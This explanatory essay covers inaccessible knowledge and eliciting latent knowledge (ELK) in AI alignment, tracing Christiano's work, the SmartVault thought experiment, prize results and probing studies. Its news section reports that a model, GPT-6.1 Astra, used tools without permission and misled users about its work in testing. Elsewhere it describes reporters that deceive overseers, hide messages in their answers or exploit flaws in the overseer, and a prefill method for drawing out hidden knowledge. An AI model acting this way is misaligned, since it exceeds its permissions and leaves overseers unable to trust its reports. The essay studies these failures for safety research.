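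### Why documented cases tend to be accessible

None of these cases clearly meets Christiano's definition, but that is only weak evidence that inaccessible knowledge is rare. To show that a model knows something, researchers need the answer from another source, such as a hospital file, the result of a game, the teacher's instruction or a proof checker. Trainers can use that same source to check the model. Researchers would therefore find mostly accessible knowledge even if models had a lot of inaccessible knowledge.

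The cases also provide little evidence about whether a model would conceal what it knows. The medical networks and AlphaZero can't answer a question in words, so they could not report or hide anything. When Hu and colleagues asked language models to repeat their tuned instructions, many of the answers were generic or confused, but nothing in training had encouraged the models to hide the instructions.

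Evidence of inaccessible knowledge would have to be indirect. Suppose a network predicts which patients will visit a clinic next month, and it tracks how much pain each of them is in because pain makes people seek help. The records list visits and prescriptions but don't measure pain directly. A researcher might find a number inside the network that rises and falls with visits and prescriptions and conclude that it represents pain, but it could equally represent how readily each patient complains. Patients' own pain ratings wouldn't settle the question, because they also depend on how readily people complain. Accurate predictions wouldn't settle it either, because the network could predict visits well by tracking either one.

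## When using uncheckable knowledge gives a competitive advantage

People can refuse to act on knowledge they can't check. The clinic in the last example could ignore the network's supposed measure of pain and lose little. Christiano's concern in 2020 was that refusing might become expensive if other people, or other AI systems, did not refuse. His argument has three premises:

1. People care about inaccessible facts, so they can't judge plans by accessible consequences alone.
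2. Inaccessible facts give a competitive advantage, so agents that ignore them lose to agents that use them.
3. Some AI systems can use these facts to gain influence, for instance because they pursue a long-term goal that is accessible.

If all three are true, such systems could divert much of civilisation's resources to purposes that nobody wants.

### The company run on A/B tests

If someone cared only about living a long time and could check how long people live, they could ask an AI which actions extend life and then take those actions. But people mostly care about what is happening, not what appears to be happening. For example, they want others to be happy rather than to smile at cameras.

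An AI could instead help people get money, safety and influence now, and leave the question of how to use them for later. Christiano thought this would also require inaccessible facts, because people would need to know which plan would put them in a good position next year.

Christiano asked readers to imagine a company that makes every decision by A/B test, showing two versions of something to different customers and keeping the one that scores better. Suppose each change to its website raises sales by 0.5% but also makes the code 2% slower to work on. The test measures only sales, so the company adopts the change. After 50 such changes, sales are up 28%, but any further change takes 2.7 times as long to make. He expected the company to use up everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and its ability to hire.

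Real companies avoid this because engineers complain about bad code and managers listen. Christiano worried that superhuman businesses will depend on equally important facts that no person can see. The example shows how much a company can lose by ignoring such facts, but not how many there will be. Competitors could make things worse by offering deals that bring a visible gain but cause hidden harm, such as a leak of critical information.

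### One particular goal or any goal

An AI can plan for the long term only if it can predict how well each plan will serve its goal. A model trained to predict its reward over the next 50 minutes might also predict its reward over the next 50 years. If it didn't, it might instead plan around some other quantity that its internal representation happens to make easy to predict.

For an AI to help people flourish, one particular quantity has to be accessible, whereas any accessible long-term goal that influence helps to achieve is enough to make an AI dangerous.

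Suppose there are 100 possible long-term goals, including human flourishing, and each has an independent 5% chance of being accessible. The chance that at least one is accessible is over 99%, but the chance for human flourishing is still 5%. The gap is smaller if the accessibility of the goals depends on the same thing. If all of them become accessible whenever long-range prediction works, and none otherwise, both chances are 5%. An accessible goal does no harm until somebody builds a system that pursues it, deliberately or by accident. Christiano treated whether that would happen as a separate question.

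A reader suggested having the AI increase a person's average ability to achieve many different goals, which is roughly what having resources means. This would avoid the need to specify what people ultimately want. Christiano agreed that a way to measure this average ability would be progress, although it would leave out other things that matter, such as people's safety and their ability to think clearly about what they want. But as the reader acknowledged, the average is also inaccessible, because it depends on how well the person could achieve goals they will never pursue.

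### The strategy-stealing assumption

Game theorists use an argument called strategy stealing to show that, in games like noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applied the idea to unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people don't share. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they decide they want. If so, people who start with 99% of the world's resources should keep about 99% of the influence.

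Inaccessible information can break the assumption even if the comparable strategy exists, because people also have to recognise that strategy. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips can tell which plan leads to the most paperclips, but people can't tell which plan leaves them well placed. The AI will then choose better plans for its goal than people choose for theirs.

How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap. If people start with 99% of resources and theirs grow by 5% a year, an unaligned AI with the other 1% catches up in about 99 years if its resources grow by 10% a year, or about 485 years if they grow by 6%. Christiano's argument doesn't establish which growth rate is closer to the truth.

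Wei Dai thought the assumption conflicted with Christiano's aim that an AI should be corrigible, which here means that it respects its user's short-term preferences. Users make mistakes, and an AI that respects mistaken preferences will do worse than one that pursues its goals without that constraint. For example, users may not understand a complex strategy, and then they can't copy it. Dai also suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that a system was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete.

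Christiano replied that he meant what users would want on reflection, which includes gaining influence they can use later. The AI that people deploy would learn from a more capable one that judges how much each resource is worth. Strategy stealing therefore depends on informed oversight, because the more capable AI must know everything the unaligned AIs know and use it in those judgements. In 2020 Christiano agreed with Dai that the judgement this AI would need to make, of how good a situation really is, may be inaccessible.

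### Refusing actions nobody understands

Dai proposed the obvious way to avoid the danger, which is for the overseer to give a low score to any action whose rationale it can't follow. He accepted that this would limit the agent to the overseer's performance, but thought amplification could raise that performance later. Christiano replied, as with the inscrutable particle accelerator design, that people would permanently give up every action that works for reasons nobody can state.

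A company that refuses plans its people don't understand may lose business to one that accepts them. Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans. People understand 60 of them, which are worth 1 point each. Of the other 40, 38 are worth 3 points each and two do 100 points of damage each. Accepting everything yields 174 points of benefit and 200 of damage, so society as a whole would do better to accept only the 60 plans people understand. But if three-quarters of the damage falls on outsiders, the company bears only 50 points of it and gains 124 by accepting everything, compared with 60 by accepting only the plans people understand.

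Christiano once said that competitive pressure is "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, because people can't take things slowly when others won't. He also guessed that without it, a problem perhaps a third as large would remain, since most people want to be richer next year. Developers could agree to refuse plans that rely on uncheckable knowledge, or researchers could find a way to make safe systems just as effective.

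Refusing an AI's unexplained proposals may reduce the risk but not remove it, because people also rely on whatever has worked before and, as Dai pointed out, can be fooled in the same way.

Refusing confusing actions also doesn't stop harmful actions that seem easy to understand. Another participant in the discussion imagined an agent that searches for plans that serve a malicious goal but look good when given an ordinary explanation. Dai answered that further training should favour agents that care more about looking good and less about the malicious goal, until the goal disappears. But he agreed that this was unsafe when the agent is much more powerful than the overseer, because an agent trained to look good will eventually find flaws in the overseer's judgement.

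Dai also doubted that an agent trained by a resource-intensive overseer could compete with one trained on a simple reward. An agent that has to predict a complicated judge may use much of its capacity to do so, leaving less for finding good actions.

### Two dissenting views

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, expects a trade-off between safety and performance that no method can remove. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips uses everything it knows to work out how to make them. An AI trained to imitate what a person would conclude after long thought uses its knowledge only to predict that conclusion, so it performs worse. Kosoy thinks any method of putting the rest of its knowledge to use would either create another way to attack the system or add some other overhead.

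She therefore hopes for a limited period in which people have aligned superhuman AI and nobody has deployed an unaligned system powerful enough to transform the world. People would use that period to build defences, so their AI could be less efficient than an unaligned one as long as it was good enough for this job. Getting such a period would be hard. In 2018 Christiano thought that the first developers of powerful AI would probably be surrounded by systems almost as good as theirs, and would have little time to be selective about how they used AI.

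Rohin Shah hopes that AI reasoning will transfer to questions nobody can check. If it does, a well-intentioned AI can use the same knowledge as a hostile one, so people who rely on the well-intentioned one would be at little competitive disadvantage. An AI could still have the wrong goals, but people wouldn't have to give up useful knowledge to avoid that danger.

### Do organisations accept work they haven't checked?

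*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

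The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The total grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
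|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Before the change, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. The company now handles 310 pull requests in the time it used to handle 100, and about 99 of them have no human review, roughly nine times as many as before. Reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment.

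The share of code changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss some defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. An overseer who looked only at reversals couldn't tell good code from code with flaws that nobody had found.

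The study shows that at least one company accepted much more work that no person had checked once such work became easy to produce. It gives less support to Christiano's second premise, because the pressure came from a manager's target rather than a rival, and people could have checked the code if they had had time.

The same may happen to other kinds of review. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects that AI will eventually both write and review scientific papers, because people can't read as fast as AI writes. The paper is an opinion piece and has no data on how reviewers behave.

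OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, points the other way. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), published on 29 September, cites the New York Times as reporting that OpenAI had scrapped the release, planned for October 2026, because the model didn't meet its safety standards. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026), published on 6 October, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work.

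According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), the fault came partly from OpenAI's effort to improve the model by making it work more independently and not give up at obstacles. In tests, it sometimes went too far to finish a task. It tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done.

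OpenAI therefore held back a more persistent model while competing with several other companies, so companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. But its tests had revealed the problem. Testers can compare a model's report with a log of its actions, and see whether it used a tool without permission. They would have had no such reason to stop a model whose faults they couldn't recognise. OpenAI also gave up less than it would have by abandoning the work, because Origo reports that the company can train the underlying model further.

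## From informed oversight to eliciting latent knowledge

OpenAI's testers could recognise the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, but when testers can't recognise a model's fault, developers have to get the information from the model itself. In December 2021 Christiano and two colleagues presented this as a separate research problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Over five years, he had revised his view of what an overseer needs, and this led him to the problem.

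### How the question changed

In 2016 Christiano started from an overseer stronger than the agent and found that this might not be enough.

By about 2019 he required the overseer to know everything the agent knew about an action, and he still hoped that a person working with copies of the model could do this.

In 2020 he concluded that amplification would eventually miss some of that knowledge, and he widened the question from how good one proposed action is to anything a model knows and uses. Throughout, he required a safe method to be competitive, meaning nearly as capable as the unsafe alternative.

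### Letting people do the generalising

About a month after describing inaccessible information, Christiano suggested a possible way to deal with it. A person who had studied all of a model's training data might understand what the model has learned, but nobody can read that much. He proposed searching for a body of background material, $Z$, that would teach a person the same things. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

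Let $D$ be a set of inputs $x$ with known labels $y$. The search looks for the $Z$ that maximises

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z).$$

$\text{Prior}(Z)$ is how plausible a person finds $Z$ before seeing the data. $P(y \mid x, Z)$ is the probability a person gives to the correct label if they take $Z$ as true. The search needs far more of these judgements than people can make, so developers train models to imitate the judgements. People then use the best $Z$ to answer new questions, and developers train a network on their answers.

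Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. A network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that a photograph with white pixels at the bottom shows a husky. Suppose the snow rule fits slightly better and gives the correct label a probability of 99% on each of 50 photographs, against 95% for the wolf rule. The data then favour the snow rule by a factor of about 8. But if a person initially thinks the wolf rule is 10,000 times as plausible, it remains more than 1,000 times as plausible after the data are counted, and people who use it will recognise a husky on grass.

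In ordinary training, the way a network handles unfamiliar cases depends on how it happens to generalize. Here people decide how to extend what was learned to those cases, and the network only imitates them on the kinds of question it was trained on. It therefore never faces unfamiliar questions, where it could switch to saying what its trainers would believe.

The hard part is finding a form for $Z$. A text can describe a husky, but it is much less clear how to teach a person to predict a protein's shape. Barnes also considered making $Z$ a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that neuron 327 detects dog ears. The notes might be wrong, since calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the data just as well. A person could reject that note after seeing the "husky" detector respond when there was no sign of ears, a tail or a fluffy coat. But Barnes didn't know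 what notes would let people use everything a network knows.

She saw a resemblance to microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge without deploying the network. Both proposals need the network's knowledge in a form that people can understand, and such a form may not always exist.

### Honest answers in 2021

This work left Christiano more optimistic than he had been a month earlier. By June 2021, however, when he wrote *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he expected that $Z$ would sometimes need a neural network to translate between the model's thinking and human language. Training that translator raises the earlier problem of getting the intended policy, which reports what the model believes, rather than the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answers score best.

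Christiano now studied that difficulty directly. Suppose an AI trades shares and also answers questions, and it buys a stock because it has inferred that two companies' executives are negotiating a merger. He wanted the AI to mention the merger and the talks. In 2016 he had wanted an AI to explain its decisions, but now he asked only that it tell people as much as it could about the world.

He also considered preventing the model from learning about people, so that it couldn't predict what its trainers would say. This would have dealt with the problems he had listed, but it looked hard to do.

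Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano's disagreement with them was mostly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard. He also wanted evidence, and in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* he asked whether models trained to answer honestly where people can check would stay honest where people can't. He thought experiments could already reveal a lot about this, and knew of nobody planning any.

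### The vault and the diamond

The simple hard case appeared that December. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. People can watch a camera but can't operate all the machinery, so an AI does it for them:

1. A network called the predictor receives the first part of the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
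2. People judge the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best.

The best-looking video may come from a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or shows the camera a recording. This is the same problem as with the weakened intrusion detector, except that here people approve a predicted result instead of a past one.

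More cameras would help, and so would sending someone to look, but a powerful enough system might defeat those checks too. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues mention, AI systems incapacitate the visitors and write their report. The researchers also disliked the idea of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that was supposed to guard it.

The predictor already contained the information that Christiano and colleagues wanted. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, it has to take the fake or the recording into account. The researchers therefore added a reporter, a second output that can use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

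### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use simple situations, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of how each variable's probability depends on others.

The two diagrams can have different variables. The person's might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's has a variable for what occupies each point in space. An honest reporter, the direct translator, finds the point that contains the diamond and works out which of the person's descriptions fits it.

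The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Christiano had already written down an idealised form of this earlier in 2021, in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\omega$ is what the person observes, $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $O(s)$ is what the person would observe in that state. The person works out how likely each state is given the observation, then uses those probabilities to answer. Suppose the person thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a thief has left a perfect fake. The video would show a diamond in either case, so the person still gives 99.9% to the real diamond and answers yes, even if the predictor assigns a probability near 100% to the fake.

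| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training questions include only cases like those in the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score, so the scores don't determine which one training will produce. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, just as they favour the instrumental policy, but Christiano and colleagues set them aside because the problem looked hard enough without them.

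The human simulator is a particular form of the instrumental policy. But the ELK problem has no agent with something to hide, since the predictor only predicts videos and the search program only looks for good ones. Christiano and colleagues also limited themselves to clear questions with clear answers. Whether a diamond is still there has a clear answer if a thief swaps it for a fake, but not if someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years.

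### Builders and breakers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* tests ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder must then show that the situation contradicts itself, show that the strategy would still succeed there, or propose a new strategy.

The breaker wins by describing a model that understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. The situation doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. They also expected worst cases to be easier to study, because a researcher can reject an idea with a simple example, without running an experiment.

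This standard is useful for finding weaknesses, but a strategy that loses the game might still work on most real systems. Christiano and colleagues thought that even some of the simplest approaches, which nobody had explored thoroughly, could contribute to practical attempts to align AI.

### Looking for better training answers

One way to separate the two reporters is to have a person operate the vault and label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while someone watching thinks of three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the watcher loses points.

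But training could produce a reporter that reasons with human concepts better than any single person does. It would check all 100 weaknesses, find number 9 and match the operator's label. A more capable AI might then corrupt the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that no human theory includes. The reporter would still answer that the diamond was safe, because no combination of human concepts would lead it to any other conclusion.

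People could learn about such effects from AI assistants, as amplification proposes. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that debate, amplification or a similar method works as well as anyone could hope. The assistants do research and explain their findings honestly, as far as their ability and resources allow. People then learn about the transistors, an operator uses that knowledge in an attack, and a reporter limited to the old ideas gives the wrong answer in training.

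The breaker replies that some knowledge may take less computing to acquire by training a network than by research that people can follow. Predicting how proteins fold, for example, may take much less computing than explaining why each one folds as it does. Suppose the predictor took 100 units of computing to train and developers can spend ten more to make it honest. If explaining everything the predictor learned would take 300 units, people will understand only part of it when the budget runs out. A reporter that uses the best concepts people have by then will get every training answer right but miss an attack that depends on what people don't yet understand.

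This objection concerns the resources that explanation requires, so it would lose its force if explanation required few resources or if developers were willing to spend them. Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder might show that people doing research can learn anything a network can. But nobody had shown this, and they considered a possible failure enough to reject the strategy.

Imitative generalisation tries to close the gap by having people adopt the best model that the same amount of computing can find. But that model may have no variable for diamonds. It might describe the vault using billions of quantities that predict the video extremely well, none of which corresponds to a familiar object. A person could then follow its rules and predict every frame without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room.

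Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, because the model and the person divide the world into different things. They were more concerned about networks that mix many kinds of patterns in ways people have no language for than about an AI that simply reasons about atoms where people reason about objects, which they thought was unlikely.

They also saw some hope, because understanding a model may take much less time than discovering it. Suppose aliens gave us the code of a simulation containing our world and a way to watch it on a screen. Discovering that code ourselves might take tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts corresponded to tables and people might take only a few. If people can recognise the right correspondence once they have the model, developers might be able to train a reporter to find it. Christiano and colleagues couldn't say how people would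 recognise it, and they didn't know whether this question made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Penalties for the human simulator

If better answers can't distinguish the two reporters, developers could penalise a feature of how the human simulator works. The human simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour honesty, contrary to the simplicity argument of 2020.

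A penalty on description length stops favoring the translator when the predictor gets large. Suppose the human model takes a million bits to describe, however capable the AI is, and the translator needs one bit for every 100 of the predictor's variables. With ten million variables, the translator takes 100,000 bits and the penalty favors it. With a billion, it takes ten million bits and the penalty favors the human simulator.

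Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time more promising. The human simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the video, while the direct translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. The direct translator's advantage might grow as the AI grows, provided that the training questions are hard enough. The researchers couldn't design such a set of questions, but they couldn't rule out that one exists.

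They also considered rewarding reporters that can answer before the predictor has finished calculating. The direct translator can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator seems to have to wait for the finished video. But a robber might first make the camera show a recording, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the recording is running, people are certain to see a diamond, but the theft itself is still uncertain. The human simulator can therefore answer first.

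### What the prizes turned up

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the problem, offered prizes for new strategies. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal generally earned a prize if it survived every counterexample already listed. The organisers then found a new counterexample for each main family of proposals.

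Several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what happens behind the camera. If the diamond is safe in one scenario and gone in another, but the videos are identical, the direct translator gives different answers and the human simulator doesn't. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state to pick a random story consistent with the video, so its answers would vary without being accurate.

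Others wanted the answers to be useful to a second AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state. This rules out random stories, but a reporter can hide messages in its answers. With 20 yes-or-no questions whose answers people can't check, it could send any of about a million messages. Entrants proposed limiting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. The organisers replied that the reporter could still choose many details, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. They counted this as an additional pessimistic assumption, so they awarded prizes to proposals that failed only in this way.

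Another winning idea compared nearly identical situations. Suppose a robber puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera in one second, then tries again in half a second, and keeps halving the time. On the tenth attempt, the picture goes up in about two milliseconds, between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so the direct translator's answers barely change, while the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". Developers could penalise such jumps, but they would have to use the predictor's internal state to measure how similar two situations are, and that state may not change smoothly with the world. For example, if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" greatly changes the meaning even though the text is almost the same.

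The organisers were surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but said that most explored approaches they had already considered. In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues had hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or have a clear idea of why the problem was hard. The prizes came closer to the second goal, since each round of the game showed more exactly when the human simulator wins.

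### Reading answers from inside the network

Researchers have meanwhile run experiments of the kind that Christiano had asked for. Many of them look for the answer in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A common tool is the linear probe, which adds up the activations $h$ with learned weights $w$ and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

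The researcher chooses $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for true statements and low for false ones in a set of labelled examples.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites an influential early test by Mallen and Belrose, who used "quirky" models trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts. Linear probes could recover the correct answers from the activations even when the models answered wrongly. Research cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* found similar directions in the activations without using labels. It also found that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that larger models do this better.

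These results support the premise of ELK, that a model can represent a fact it doesn't report, but they don't show that a probe will track the truth rather than what people believe. Suppose a network represents both whether the diamond is in the vault and whether a person would think so. If the two agree on all 1,000 labelled examples used to train a probe, the probe may track either one. A quirky model is an easier case because the researchers know the correct answers and can check whether the probe tracks them.

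*MechELK* (2026) adds a check for coincidences. Its method finds parts of the network that seem to hold the relevant knowledge, changes their activity to test whether the network uses them, and then strengthens that activity so that the knowledge shows up in the output. The paper reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. The check shows that a representation affects the output, but a human simulator's representation of what people believe would also pass, because the simulator uses it to produce its answers.

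Some newer methods train a system to describe a model's activations in words. One approach trains a separate decoder, while *Split Personality Training* trains an alternative personality within the model itself, which has direct access to the model's internal states. The paper cites research in which models explained their own calculations better than other models could. A system trained to describe activations is a modern version of the ELK reporter, and it has the same weakness wherever its training relies on answers that people have checked.

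### Secrets that researchers plant

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of language models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. In one family, the model's replies are consistent with knowing that the user is a woman, but it says it doesn't know the user's sex when asked. The researchers then tried many techniques for drawing out the secret, including some that look inside the network, and measured whether each one helped another language model guess it.

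Many of the techniques improved on simple baselines. In those that did best in every setting, the researcher doesn't look inside the network, but writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. For example, a reply that already begins "The user I'm talking to is a" leaves the model little room for a denial.

This resembles the problem of inaccessible information in that the model uses knowledge it doesn't report when asked, but here the secret already has a simple description. A model that knows the user is a woman can already put that fact into words, and training has only taught it not to. A predictor whose variables don't include diamonds lacks a translation from those variables into statements about diamonds, and supplying the first words of a sentence doesn't provide one.

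A human simulator also differs from a model that keeps a secret, because it answers by predicting what a person would say instead of working out the true answer and then denying it. Given the opening "The diamond on the pedestal is actually", it might simply predict how a person who had seen the video would finish the sentence.

Planted secrets are still a useful minimum test. A technique that can't find a secret the researchers planted, in words they chose, is unlikely to find something nobody has a name for. Cywiński and colleagues released their models and code so that others could compare techniques on the same secrets. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because researchers can keep adjusting a technique until it finds the secrets they know about.

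AlphaZero's chess concepts come closer to the translation problem, because AlphaZero learned them without anyone planting them and nobody had words for them. But researchers could tell a good move from a bad one by playing out the game. The vault's owner has no similar test, because a perfect fake would look the same on camera however long the owner waited.
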